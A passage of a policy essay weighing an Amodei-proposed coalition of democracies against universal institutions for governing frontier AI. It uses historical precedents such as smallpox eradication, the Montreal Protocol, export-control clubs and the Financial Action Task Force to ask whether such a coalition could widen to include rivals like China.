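A pathogen or a computer worm spreads regardless of which countries belong to a coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a US-China halt without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before a third country's developers caught up. Any coalition that leaves out a capable country has a gap in its coverage, and the gap matters more as training gets cheaper.

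Universal institutions also have a stronger claim to speak for the people affected. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Billions of people would live outside a coalition of democracies, including most of those whose governments are poor or authoritarian, and they would bear the risks without even indirect representation. A representative of an undemocratic government is a poor substitute for a vote, but can at least object on the country's behalf.

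*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, the Current Affairs article that criticised the entente, bases its case on the danger of war. It compares Amodei's coalition with the alliances of 1914, when two armed blocs turned a local conflict into a world war. It also accuses him of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. The article argues that Americans should strengthen the United Nations' ability to regulate technology, and that international law is weak partly because the United States treats it as weak.

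The security dilemma is a serious problem for the entente. The argument about international law is also better than it may sound, because people who dismiss a UN agency as powerless often treat American opposition as fixed, although Washington could change its policy. But the article does not explain how the UN would inspect a data centre or act against a country with a veto. American support would help with neither problem if China or Russia refused to cooperate.

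The eradication of smallpox shows what a global agency can achieve and what its limits are. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign at the World Health Organization in 1958, and the Americans and Soviets both supported it through the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Every country gained, and none had to give up anything it considered vital. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly producing the virus as a weapon. Sharing reports of AI accidents is much like the vaccination campaign, because a country gives up little by warning others. Limiting the training of frontier models is closer to disarmament, which depends less on universal membership than on inspectors and a credible response to cheating.

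### Whether a coalition can widen

Amodei hopes his coalition will eventually include the whole world. Several international clubs have grown this way, but few of them first tried to contain a country they later admitted.

The world trade system began in 1947 as an agreement among 23 countries, and the World Trade Organization now has 166 members. China's entry in 2001, after 15 years of negotiation, is the most famous example of a club admitting a rival, but Anthropic's Chhabra regards it as a mistake. Anthropic would presumably set tougher entry terms, which China would have less reason to accept.

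The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN country is now a member. This mixture of trade limits and benefits closely resembles Amodei's. However, a government could join by controlling a list of chemicals, regardless of how it treated its critics. Substitutes were also fairly cheap, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI may have no substitute.

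Export clubs have a mixed record. CoCom never admitted the Soviet Union. It closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start in 1996. Wassenaar needs consensus to change its lists, so Russia can block updates, and since the invasion of Ukraine the United States and its allies have increasingly adopted controls outside it. The Soviet Union and six other countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test to coordinate limits on nuclear exports, and China joined in 2004. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear technology from third countries even though they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. This is a better precedent for the MIRI agreement, led by the United States and China, than for a coalition against China.

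Perhaps the best model for Amodei's coalition is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It had 16 members at first. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards, although no treaty obliges them to. Members, including the United States, assess one another, and the task force publishes a list of places with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. But the task force has a permanent secretariat and a regular inspection procedure, and Amodei has proposed neither for his coalition.

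Clubs of countries have found it easiest to admit rivals when the entry requirements covered one subject, such as chemicals or bank records. The coalition's requirements cover repression as well as safety, so India or Indonesia could plausibly meet them, but China probably couldn't without changing how it governs. Amodei could keep those requirements for sharing chips and support a separate group for safety tests and incident reports. China could join the second group based on what its companies disclosed, without receiving any Nvidia chips.
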